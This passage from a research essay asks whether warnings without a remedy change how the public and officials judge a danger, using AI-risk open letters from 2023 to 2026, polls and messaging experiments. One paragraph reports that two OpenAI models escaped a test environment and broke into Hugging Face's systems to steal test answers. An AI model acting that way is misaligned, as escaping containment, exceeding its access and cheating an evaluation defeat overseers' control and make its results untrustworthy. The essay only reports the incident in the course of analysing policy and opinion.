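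Ozone was also an unusually easy case. Grundmann notes that five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, and these companies could hope to sell the replacements. Historians also have more reason to study a problem that governments solved than one that officials quietly dropped because they saw no solution. So if the lack of a remedy does make officials doubt a danger, the best examples may be in files that few people have read.

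A survey experiment on officials could separate these explanations. Legislators or civil servants would all read the same estimate of a harm. One group would also read that an affordable measure exists, a second that experts disagree about measures, and a third that no measure is known, while a fourth would read nothing about measures. They would then estimate the harm, rate how solvable the problem is, and say whether they would put it on the agenda. If Wildavsky and Kingdon are right, the lack of a remedy should make officials less likely to put the problem on the agenda but have little effect on their estimates of the harm.

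Officials are hard to recruit in large numbers. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between just two groups would take about 800 people, and the United States Congress has 535 members. If half of them took part, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.34 standard deviations. Civil servants are more numerous, but those who prepare a briefing may respond differently from those who decide whether to act on it. Many officials would also guess that someone might publish their answers, so the researchers would have to guarantee anonymity. Even then, some officials would probably give the answer that suited their department.

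## Warnings about AI issued with and without a remedy, 2023 to 2026

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about one group of chemicals, so anyone who believed them could guess the remedy. People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide whether to name one. They disagree about what to do, so a letter that asks for one measure may lose signatures from people who are equally worried but prefer another. The main public warnings since 2023 differ in whether they name a remedy, so we can roughly compare who signed them and how others responded.

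### A six-month pause, March 2023

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a more powerful model called GPT-4 in March 2023. The same month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of new technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked AI companies to "immediately pause" training any model more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months. They argued that companies were in an "out-of-control race" and that nobody was planning for the technology with enough care.

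When Fortune (2023) reported on the letter, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, also signed (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems*). A year later, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, put the total at more than 30,000.

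Few signatories worked at the leading companies. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google rejected the call for a voluntary pause. Fortune (2023) later reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

Altman objected to a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, but he did not deny that AI was dangerous. The pause would have given OpenAI's rivals time to catch up, so he had a commercial reason to object however dangerous he thought AI was.

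Two months after the letter called for a six-month moratorium, Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* noted that nobody had put one into effect. By the time the six months ran out, prominent signatories were calling for regulation, as the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI Development* (2023) describes.

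### One sentence without a remedy, May 2023

In May 2023, by contrast, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a warning that proposed no measures. Its signatories declared in a single 22-word sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023).

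Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, explained why in an interview for Roose (2023), *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. He said the organisers had decided against proposing dozens of possible measures, because a long list "dilutes the message". He wanted to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or how to prevent them. He gave O'Brien the same explanation.

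The organisers had a second reason, which had little to do with remedies. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks". Hendrycks thought many experts were privately worried but wrongly believed that only a handful of others agreed. A short statement let them see how many shared their concern without committing anyone to a policy.

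More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who ran three of the leading AI companies. The AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton also signed. No leaders from Meta signed.

Altman's two decisions are a useful comparison because they were only two months apart. He declined to sign the March letter, which proposed a remedy, but signed the later statement, which did not. Anyone who had used the letter's signatures to estimate how many AI executives took the danger seriously would have missed him. He had remedies in mind when he signed the statement. A week earlier, he and two colleagues had proposed cooperation between the leading companies, more technical research and an international body similar to the one that oversees nuclear energy. He had also supported government licences for makers of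 the largest models.

The 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI names no remedy, but by calling mitigation of that risk a "global priority" it implies that effort would do some good. Someone who thought AI was likely to kill everyone and that nobody could prevent it would have had little reason to sign.

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". The Center for AI Safety's newsletter also pointed to a change in Washington, where the White House press secretary had laughed at a question about extinction a few months earlier, but the administration's new research plan called for work on "existential risk". The newsletter gives no evidence that the statement caused the change.

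Critics complained that AI companies were exaggerating the power of their products and distracting people from rules for existing harms. Others argued about stopping AI development, which the May statement hadn't called for. Susannah Shattuck, of the AI governance company Credo AI, said in InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement* that the March letter, and potentially the May statement, got the response to the danger wrong. Even if there were a tiny chance of massive harm, she said, the answer was to develop safety measures at the same pace as AI, not to stop. If organisers leave out a remedy, readers may assume they mean the one they heard most recently.

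The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thinks this did lasting damage. He declined to sign the March letter but was initially glad it existed. He now considers that a mistake, because opponents have used the letter for years to suggest that anyone worried about AI must want an immediate pause. He also thinks it weakened the May statement. This is one observer's impression and is hard to check, because we can't see how people would have received the May statement without the March letter.

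### A prohibition with conditions, October 2025

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute again issued a warning with a specific request. The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. They did not ask companies to stop building ordinary AI systems.

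AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 initial signatories. The total later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety. The signatories were politically much more varied than before. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio and Hinton alongside Prince Harry, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Its list of notable signatories does not include Altman, Hassabis or Amodei.

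The organisers wrote that they wanted to make it widely known how many experts and public figures opposed a rush to superintelligence. That is close to Hendrycks's second reason, but they thought a remedy would help. Signatories described the remedy in different ways. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that experts wanted to ban superintelligence. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, insisted that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Bengio said the first task was to work out scientifically how to design systems that are incapable of harming people.

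The most detailed criticism came from Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy. He thought the statement was pleasant to sign only because it left out how a prohibition would work. He argued that governments would need to coordinate worldwide to enforce one, and that the organisation responsible might have unchecked power, which he considered a danger in itself. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz quotes much of the argument that followed Ball's criticism.

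Defenders replied that people can reasonably agree on a goal before they agree on the details. Tegmark gave the example of child labour, which campaigners wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. The blogger Scott Alexander asked why even the version that Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing.

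Ball also wrote that he would have stayed silent if the signatories had simply declared that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He was worried by the condition that developers first show it is safe, because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under such a rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, had assumed that the condition was meant to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have stayed silent. If Ball is right about himself, though, a clause that makes a remedy milder can reduce support for it, because the clause gives critics something more definite to examine.

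### Tools for slowing down, July 2026

By 2026, the leading AI companies believed they might soon automate AI research, with each generation of AI helping to build the next. On 28 July, employees of these companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. The paper asked the American government to back international work on tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

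This request differs from the others because the signatories said the remedy didn't exist yet. They said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole industry, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only for the ability to slow down later.

A security breach made the warning more urgent. OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the incident caused widespread alarm inside the companies.

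An early copy of the letter has 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the number kept rising. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes a count from the first evening, when 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Many of the employees who had not signed may not have seen the letter by then, so the count does not show how many refused.

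OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the idea. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown in AI development* that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply. The Trump administration was already using its own remedies. Nolan writes that it had suspended two of Anthropic's models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its own, with few published rules.

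The signatories still disagreed about what should happen next. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". But Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote beneath the letter that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities outstrip control* describes other disagreements. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like companies to start designing them voluntarily before the government gets involved. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

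Ball signed too. He wrote that he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to plan how to do it. By then he worked at OpenAI, AI had become much more capable, and the breach had just happened. Any of these could explain his decision, so it isn't clear that the milder request persuaded him.

The letter was misunderstood despite its careful wording. Gold's article for CNN began by reporting that staff had "urged the US government to slow the pace of artificial intelligence development", but they had asked for the means to slow it. Mowshowitz thinks the letter succeeded partly because it distinguished preparing for a slowdown from starting one and avoided words such as "pause". He adds that many opponents immediately ignored these distinctions.

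Across the four warnings, people inside the leading companies were more willing to sign when signing committed them to less. We would expect this if disagreement over remedies keeps worried people from signing. But the organisers also approached different people. The Center for AI Safety first circulated its statement among a few prominent experts, and it spread from them to the companies. Only employees of such companies could sign the 2026 letter.

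### Remedies among people who accept the danger

People who support different remedies often disagree less than they seem to, because most of the remedies are compatible. Altman has supported outside regulation, technical research and, since 2026, perhaps slowing down. Bengio signed the calls for a pause and for a prohibition, and he also wants research into safer designs. Mowshowitz signed the 2025 statement, but at least until the Hugging Face breach he opposed using existing tools to impose a general slowdown, because the tools were poor and he thought it was too early. He wanted governments to require better testing, and to make any company that failed the tests stop training its most advanced models until it could pass.

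Others prefer to rely on independent bodies. Hassabis called in 2026 for an international standards body to help set protocols for new models, and Gold reports that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea. This is milder than a halt, since companies that met the standard could keep developing models. But the body would do little if it had no power over companies that fell short.

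Legal liability would make companies pay for harm their systems cause. Hendrycks told the Lawfare podcast that the resulting restrictions on AI models would be "totally reasonable". The AI Now Institute, a research group better known for studying existing harms such as bias, made a similar proposal in 2023. The Center for AI Safety welcomed it because the same rule could cover anything from copyright infringement to the creation of chemical weapons. So people can agree on a remedy even when they disagree about which danger matters most. However, liability is a weaker remedy for extinction because no one would survive to bring a claim.

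Technical research is the least controversial remedy, and Shattuck argues for a version of it in which safety measures are developed at the same pace as AI. People disagree about whether researchers can keep up. Micah Carroll works at OpenAI on misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. He wrote beneath the 2026 letter that he fears researchers may not keep up. If he is right, they need a slowdown to give them time.

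Supporters of a slowdown disagree mainly about whether rivals would cooperate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the game theory example in which each side does better by not cooperating, although both would do better if both cooperated. In a 2023 article that the Center for AI Safety summarises, the researcher Katja Grace compared AI development to people standing on thin ice with treasure on the far shore, and argued that even a selfish person should walk, because anyone who sprints might fall in.

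Which comparison fits depends on how serious the danger is. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100 units, and a disaster would cost each of them 200. If both slow down, they share the prize safely. If one races, it gets the whole prize unless there is a disaster, and if both race, they share the prize but the risk is higher. With these invented numbers, one company can expect the following:

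| What the companies do | Risk of 10%, or 15% if both race | Risk of 30%, or 40% if both race |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 50 | 50 |
| It races and its rival slows down | 70 | 10 |
| It slows down and its rival races | −20 | −60 |
| Both race | 12.5 | −50 |

At the lower risk, the company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so only a penalty would stop it. At the higher risk, it would rather slow down if it could be sure its rival had done so too. A reliable way for the companies to check on each other might then be enough, and according to Nolan, this is one of the tools they want. But a company that expects its rival to race will also race, even at the higher risk, so the race doesn't show that companies think the danger is small.

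### Disagreement about the danger itself

Some people reject a remedy because they doubt the danger. Roose reports that sceptics in 2023 thought AI was too immature to threaten humanity and worried more about biased or incorrect answers. For them, even a well-designed pause to prevent extinction would have drawbacks and no benefit.

Doubts about the danger can be hard to tell apart from objections to the remedy. Ball's main argument in 2025 was about how governments would enforce a prohibition, but he also said that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence and superintelligence. Krishnan attacked the remedy too, but Mowshowitz reports that Krishnan didn't expect even human-level AI any time soon. One way to separate the two is to ask critics whether they would support the measure if it were cheap, enforceable and free of side effects. Critics who still say no probably doubt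 the danger. Shattuck accepted for the sake of argument that there was a small risk, and objected only to stopping development.

A critic who thinks AI executives' warnings are hype to sell their products has a reason to discount them, whether or not the executives name a remedy. This criticism is weaker against researchers without an AI product to sell, and against Hinton, who left Google so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI.

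### An experiment on controversial solutions

None of this shows how adding a remedy changes what an ordinary reader thinks of a warning. Beall, Myers and colleagues ran the closest experiment, reported in *Controversy matters* (2017). In late 2015, they randomly assigned 2,453 American adults to read one of 12 short extracts from a newspaper article by a fictional scientist, Dr Wilson, who warned about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In one version he only described the danger, and in the others he added either an uncontroversial or a controversial solution.

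For flu, the uncontroversial solution was a law requiring handwashing signs in restaurants and public buildings, and the controversial one was a law requiring every American to have an annual flu shot. For severe weather, Wilson proposed either better alerts or limits on building near the coast. Participants then rated his credibility from 1 to 8 on nine qualities, including expertise, honesty and concern for society.

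The table shows how much each solution changed his credibility compared with the version that only described the danger.

| Topic | Uncontroversial solution | Controversial solution |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38 (significant) |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28 (significant) | +0.26 (significant) |
| Climate change | +0.29 (significant) | +0.01 |

The standard deviation was 1.42, so even the largest effect, for compulsory flu shots, is only about 0.27 standard deviations. With roughly 200 people in each group, the 95% interval for each effect is about 0.28 points either way. Averaged over the four topics, an uncontroversial solution raised credibility by about 0.19 points (roughly 0.05 to 0.32). A controversial one made almost no difference, at 0.02 points (−0.12 to 0.15), although its effects for flu and severe weather went in opposite directions.

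Beall and colleagues concluded that the topic and the specific solution mattered more than the level of controversy. They suggested that compulsory flu shots were unpopular because they would affect everybody, while few people own property on the coast. The flu solutions also differed most in how controversial people found them, by 1.7 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for the other topics. A larger difference might have damaged Wilson's credibility on those topics too.

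Readers' beliefs about his motives may explain part of the result. Those who read about compulsory flu shots were less likely to think he wanted to serve the public or provide impartial information, and more likely to think his political views had influenced him. Both kinds of solution made people think he was trying to persuade them, but on flu and climate change, those who thought so found him more credible. Beall and colleagues could not assign these beliefs at random, so the beliefs may partly result from how credible people already found him.

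The experiment measured trust in the person giving the warning, not how serious people thought the danger was. Someone may dislike a scientist for proposing compulsory vaccination and still accept what he says about flu. The controversial solutions were also more unwelcome than disputed, because Wilson told readers that many other experts supported his proposal. Participants saw no reply from critics and were never told that experts disagreed, as they do about AI. A programming error also gave the credibility scale eight buttons but only seven labels, although this affected every group equally.

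With those limits in mind, organisers have little reason to think that the public finds a warning more credible without a remedy. Uncontroversial solutions never significantly reduced credibility and sometimes raised it, while a controversial one reduced it for one topic in four. A pause in training AI models would directly restrict only a few companies, so most readers might react to it more as participants did to limits on coastal building than as they did to compulsory vaccination. Hendrycks's reason for leaving out remedies was to keep a coalition of experts together, which the experiment didn't test.

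Wilson also had no obvious financial interest in his warnings. On all four topics, people who thought he was promoting himself found him slightly less credible. Executives who warn about AI while selling it are much more open to that suspicion, which could reduce trust in them more than their choice of remedy does.

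## What polls, experiments and briefings of lawmakers show about AI risk

Most Americans are worried about AI. Most also doubt that either the government or the AI companies will handle it well, and experts disagree about what to do. If the lack of an agreed remedy made people play down a danger, we might expect less worry.

Pollsters usually ask about confidence in the people who would apply a remedy, which isn't quite the same as asking whether a remedy exists. Four American polls from 2026 asked about both worry and confidence. For the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years and how confident people were in the government to regulate it effectively. CBS News (2026) asked whether government policy would ensure that people use AI appropriately. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The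 Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered threats to human survival and trust in the leaders of AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports the fourth poll, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

| Poll | Date and sample | Worry | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February, 5,119 adults | 40% expect AI to be bad for society, 16% good | 67% have little or no confidence in government regulation |
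| CBS News | 13–15 May, 2,064 adults | Most expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | Two thirds doubt that government policy will ensure appropriate use |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | 73% are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 74% have little or no trust in AI companies' leaders |
| Los Angeles Times | Published in October | 64% say AI is developing too fast | 67% disapprove of President Trump's handling of AI |

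### Worry and confidence in the same people

These totals don't show exactly how many of the people who worry also lack confidence, but they do give a minimum. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in company leaders, so at least 47% must have been both. That is at least 64% of the distrustful respondents, which is hard to reconcile with a strong denial effect, in which most people who think nobody trustworthy is in charge decide that the danger isn't real.

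A smaller effect could easily produce the same totals. For example, if concern were 70% among distrustful people and 82% among everyone else, the overall figure would still be 73%. We could rule this out only if the pollsters reported levels of concern separately for people with and without confidence.

A CBS News poll comes closest to testing whether people play down a problem when they doubt there is a remedy. People who doubted that government policy would ensure AI was used appropriately were especially likely to think it would lead to job losses, which is the opposite of what we would expect if doubt led to denial. However, the CBS article doesn't give the size of the difference, and job losses are a much milder danger than extinction. Some people may also be pessimistic in general and expect both bad policy and bad results. That could produce a positive correlation between doubt and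 worry even if losing confidence in a remedy made each of them slightly less worried.

Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in government regulation of AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026. Among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. Yet in the October poll, about three quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. If losing confidence in regulation made people play down the danger, we would expect the opposite, with Democrats by now less worried than Republicans, other things being equal.

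The presidency changed parties between the two Pew surveys, which complicates the comparison. A Democrat who distrusts the Trump administration may both expect bad regulation and think AI more dangerous because of who is regulating it. The answer "too fast" is also ambiguous, because someone can think AI is moderately dangerous and still want it to slow down until the government catches up.

### What a lack of confidence measures

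Few people who lack confidence in the government seem to think that nothing can be done. Quinnipiac University Poll reports that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and that 91% think guardrails are important. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked voters to choose between pairs of policies. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative. The group wants such rules, so it had an interest in that result, but Quinnipiac also found that most Americans support required safety standards.

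Most of the public probably thinks that a remedy for AI risk exists but hasn't been adopted. Experts know that "safety standards" could mean many things, and they disagree about which would work. Someone answering a poll may think only that AI companies should have to pass a test and that politicians haven't made them.

Like the resident who doesn't trust her council, someone with no confidence in the government has little reason to conclude that AI is safe because the government hasn't regulated it. We would therefore expect to find high concern alongside low confidence even if people do treat inaction as a sign of safety. The most useful people for testing whether they do would be those who trust the government and have noticed that it has done little about AI.

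Solution aversion is equally hard to detect in a poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a September 2026 poll of another 2,051 adults. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and worry about jobs was especially common among those who wanted the government to restrict AI. People who dislike restrictions may be playing down the danger but, as in Campbell and Kay's survey, people's views of the danger could also be shaping their views of restrictions.

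Support for a remedy depends on exactly what it is, and a conditional stop to AI development is evidently more popular than a permanent one. According to CBS News, very few Americans want to stop AI completely, partly because they think the country has to compete with China. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% thought companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% preferred to slow down.

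### Doubts about control as a reason for worry

Some people worry about AI because they doubt that anyone can control it. In *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked respondents to rate the risks to society and explain their rating in their own words. The risks were rated high or very high by 57%, and low or very low by only 6%. Of the 57%, 17% gave concern about people's ability to control AI as a reason, which amounts to roughly one in ten American adults. One man wrote that society "will be too slow to regulate and control AI".

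This is what Paul Slovic's work on dread would predict, and it is hard to explain as denial. A truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll was worried about losing his job and mentioned the film *Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. Although he felt powerless, he hadn't concluded that the threat was small.

The solvent in the well is equally poisonous whether or not anyone has a filter, but the main AI catastrophe that experts warn about is a loss of human control, so "nobody can control it" describes both the harm and the missing remedy. A respondent who gives a higher rating because she doubts that people can control AI may be estimating how likely the harm is. We can't count her answer as evidence that missing remedies make dangers in general seem larger.

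It also covers only one side of the comparison. If someone had decided that AI must be harmless because the alternative was unbearable, she wouldn't have written that as her reason.

### Believing in extinction without making it a priority

Many people who think AI could be catastrophic don't treat it as a leading political issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. About 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but most of them didn't name AI as one of their two most important issues. This group made up a quarter of all voters polled. Only 6% of all voters named AI.

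These figures imply that about 2% of voters both thought extinction was likely and put AI in their top two issues. That is about 7% of the people who expected extinction, compared with about 5% of everyone else. The figures are rounded, so the true gap could be somewhat larger or even zero. Either way, voters who expected AI to end humanity seem hardly any more likely than others to name it as a top issue.

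"Don't care" is too strong, since a voter has only two choices and may need to pay the rent this month. She may also think extinction is a century away, or have said "likely" without thinking much about it. Or she may consider AI extremely serious but give it low priority because she thinks no politician can do anything about it. The poll can't separate these explanations, but the 6% figure would be a badly wrong estimate of how many voters think AI is dangerous.

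Answers about AI's overall effects have changed more slowly than the technology. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited or more concerned, 52% said more concerned, 9% more excited and 37% both equally. A year earlier, 50% had been more concerned, a difference that could be due to chance. Gallup (2026), however, found that attitudes toward AI had become less positive after improving for two years, especially among young adults. Neither question mentions extinction, so someone may answer "concerned" because of privacy, jobs or children's homework.

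### Why people disagreed with the extinction statement

In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 people online whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and why. An earlier survey, with a different sample, had found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the comments of the 342 people in the new sample who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one reason.

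| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities are more important | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not yet a threat | 21.6% |
| AI will be under our control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fears come from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The list has no category for people who thought nothing could be done or that nobody knew of a solution. The smallest category contains two people, so such answers were probably very rare or absent. One person did write, "It is inevitable whatever AI becomes," but only after complaining that people pay too much attention to doom and too little to AI's advantages.

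This is surprising if fatalism is common, because the statement was about priority and a fatalist would have had good reason to reject it.

The 8.8% who mentioned control had nearly the opposite view. Most thought that AI would necessarily obey its programmers, and a few thought that regulation would be enough. One couldn't see why people wouldn't just shut the computer off. They thought there was an easy remedy and so took the danger less seriously, rather like the smokers in Bolton and colleagues' study who read about nicotine patches. These respondents may be wrong about how easily people can control AI, but if they were right, the risk would be lower.

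The comments are weaker evidence about defensive denial, because someone who had talked herself out of a frightening belief would write "AI won't cause extinction" and the researchers would put her in the second category. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that people's explanations may be rationalisations. The survey also predates most of the systems people now worry about. One respondent doubted the danger because Siri couldn't reliably transcribe his text messages, an objection that fewer people would make in 2026.

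### Headlines about existential risk

The following experiments show how people respond to frightening messages about AI, which is relevant to whether such messages cause denial. None of them compared people who were told that a remedy for AI risk exists with people who were told that none does.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. They tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The three experiments were run online in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi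 used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would be similar across topics.

Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, compared with the control group, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. If the standard deviation was about one point, as is typical of a five-point scale, these effects were roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. When the third experiment used a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points and was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

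Frightening headlines made people take the danger slightly more seriously or had no clear effect. This agrees with the meta-analysis of fear appeals, which found no backfire. The headlines also did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. People's ratings of the impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points out of ten in the second experiment, but not in the third.

For the capability question, Hoes and Gilardi asked people how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem. After the first experiment, they realised that this might combine likelihood with impact, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. These correspond closely to the two parts of seriousness. People rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, but rated their impact about the same. An existential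 catastrophe would be far worse than biased software, so some people were probably still thinking about likelihood when they rated impact.

Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of danger in the headlines but not whether there was a remedy. They measured support for AI policies in the second experiment, but they do not relate it to judgements of risk in their article. Researchers could easily adapt the design by giving every group the same extinction story and changing only the remedy. With 4,800 people divided equally into four groups, this experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations between any two groups.

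### Which message is most compelling

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should talk less about extinction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

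Messages about jobs ranked first on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The theme of a message made more difference than its style.

Trippenbach and colleagues' first explanation resembles defensive denial. They cite terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves psychologically against reminders of their own death, and suggest that most people will dismiss a message as bold as "everyone dies". Their other explanations, which don't depend on fear, are that people underestimate exponential growth, so rapid progress in AI sounds unrealistic to them, and that they find it hard to engage with a danger nobody has experienced.

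The results can't show which explanation is right, because the test measured how compelling the messages were, not how serious people thought each danger was. A parent may accept that AI could cause extinction and still find a message about her children more compelling. The scores are also only relative, so one theme would come last even if all 18 messages were powerful. The analysis compares themes and styles, such as warnings, appeals to consensus and personal stories, but it doesn't compare messages that offer a solution with messages that don't.

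In the paper's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, poorer people were more concerned about AI's negative effects. Trippenbach and colleagues cite other research showing that poorer people also trust institutions less, and suggest that poorer people see AI as part of a system that isn't working for them. This fits the CBS result, in which people who doubted the government were more worried. But the evidence comes from comparing groups, and poorer people also have more to fear from losing a job, which could explain their concern.

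The paper's stated aim is to mobilise the public, so it concentrates on what makes people act. Its advice may be good for that purpose even if everyone already believes in the danger.

### A talk at Harvard

An audience that has chosen to hear about extinction can show how people react to a long and frightening argument, though it is unlikely to represent the public. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views before and after the event.

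About 180 people attended the event, and 89 of them completed a survey before and after it. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The average estimate, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. The change depended on how much people already knew.

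| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Denial was evidently not the usual reaction, even among people new to the subject. Two experts lowered their estimates, but that is too few to conclude much from.

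There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. There was no control group, so we can't separate the effect of the argument from that of sitting in a room with people who found it convincing. One of the researchers had written the book under discussion. Some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after the talk, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. They may have had unrelated reasons for not answering the second, but this group would also include anyone who left early because they found the talk too distressing.

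The wording of the probability question separates seriousness from tractability unusually well. Kestin and Soares told everyone to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which serves the same purpose as Yeager and colleagues' clause "if nothing is done to stop it". But everyone therefore considered the same situation, with no outside remedy in place. The survey didn't vary the remedy or ask whether people thought one would work.

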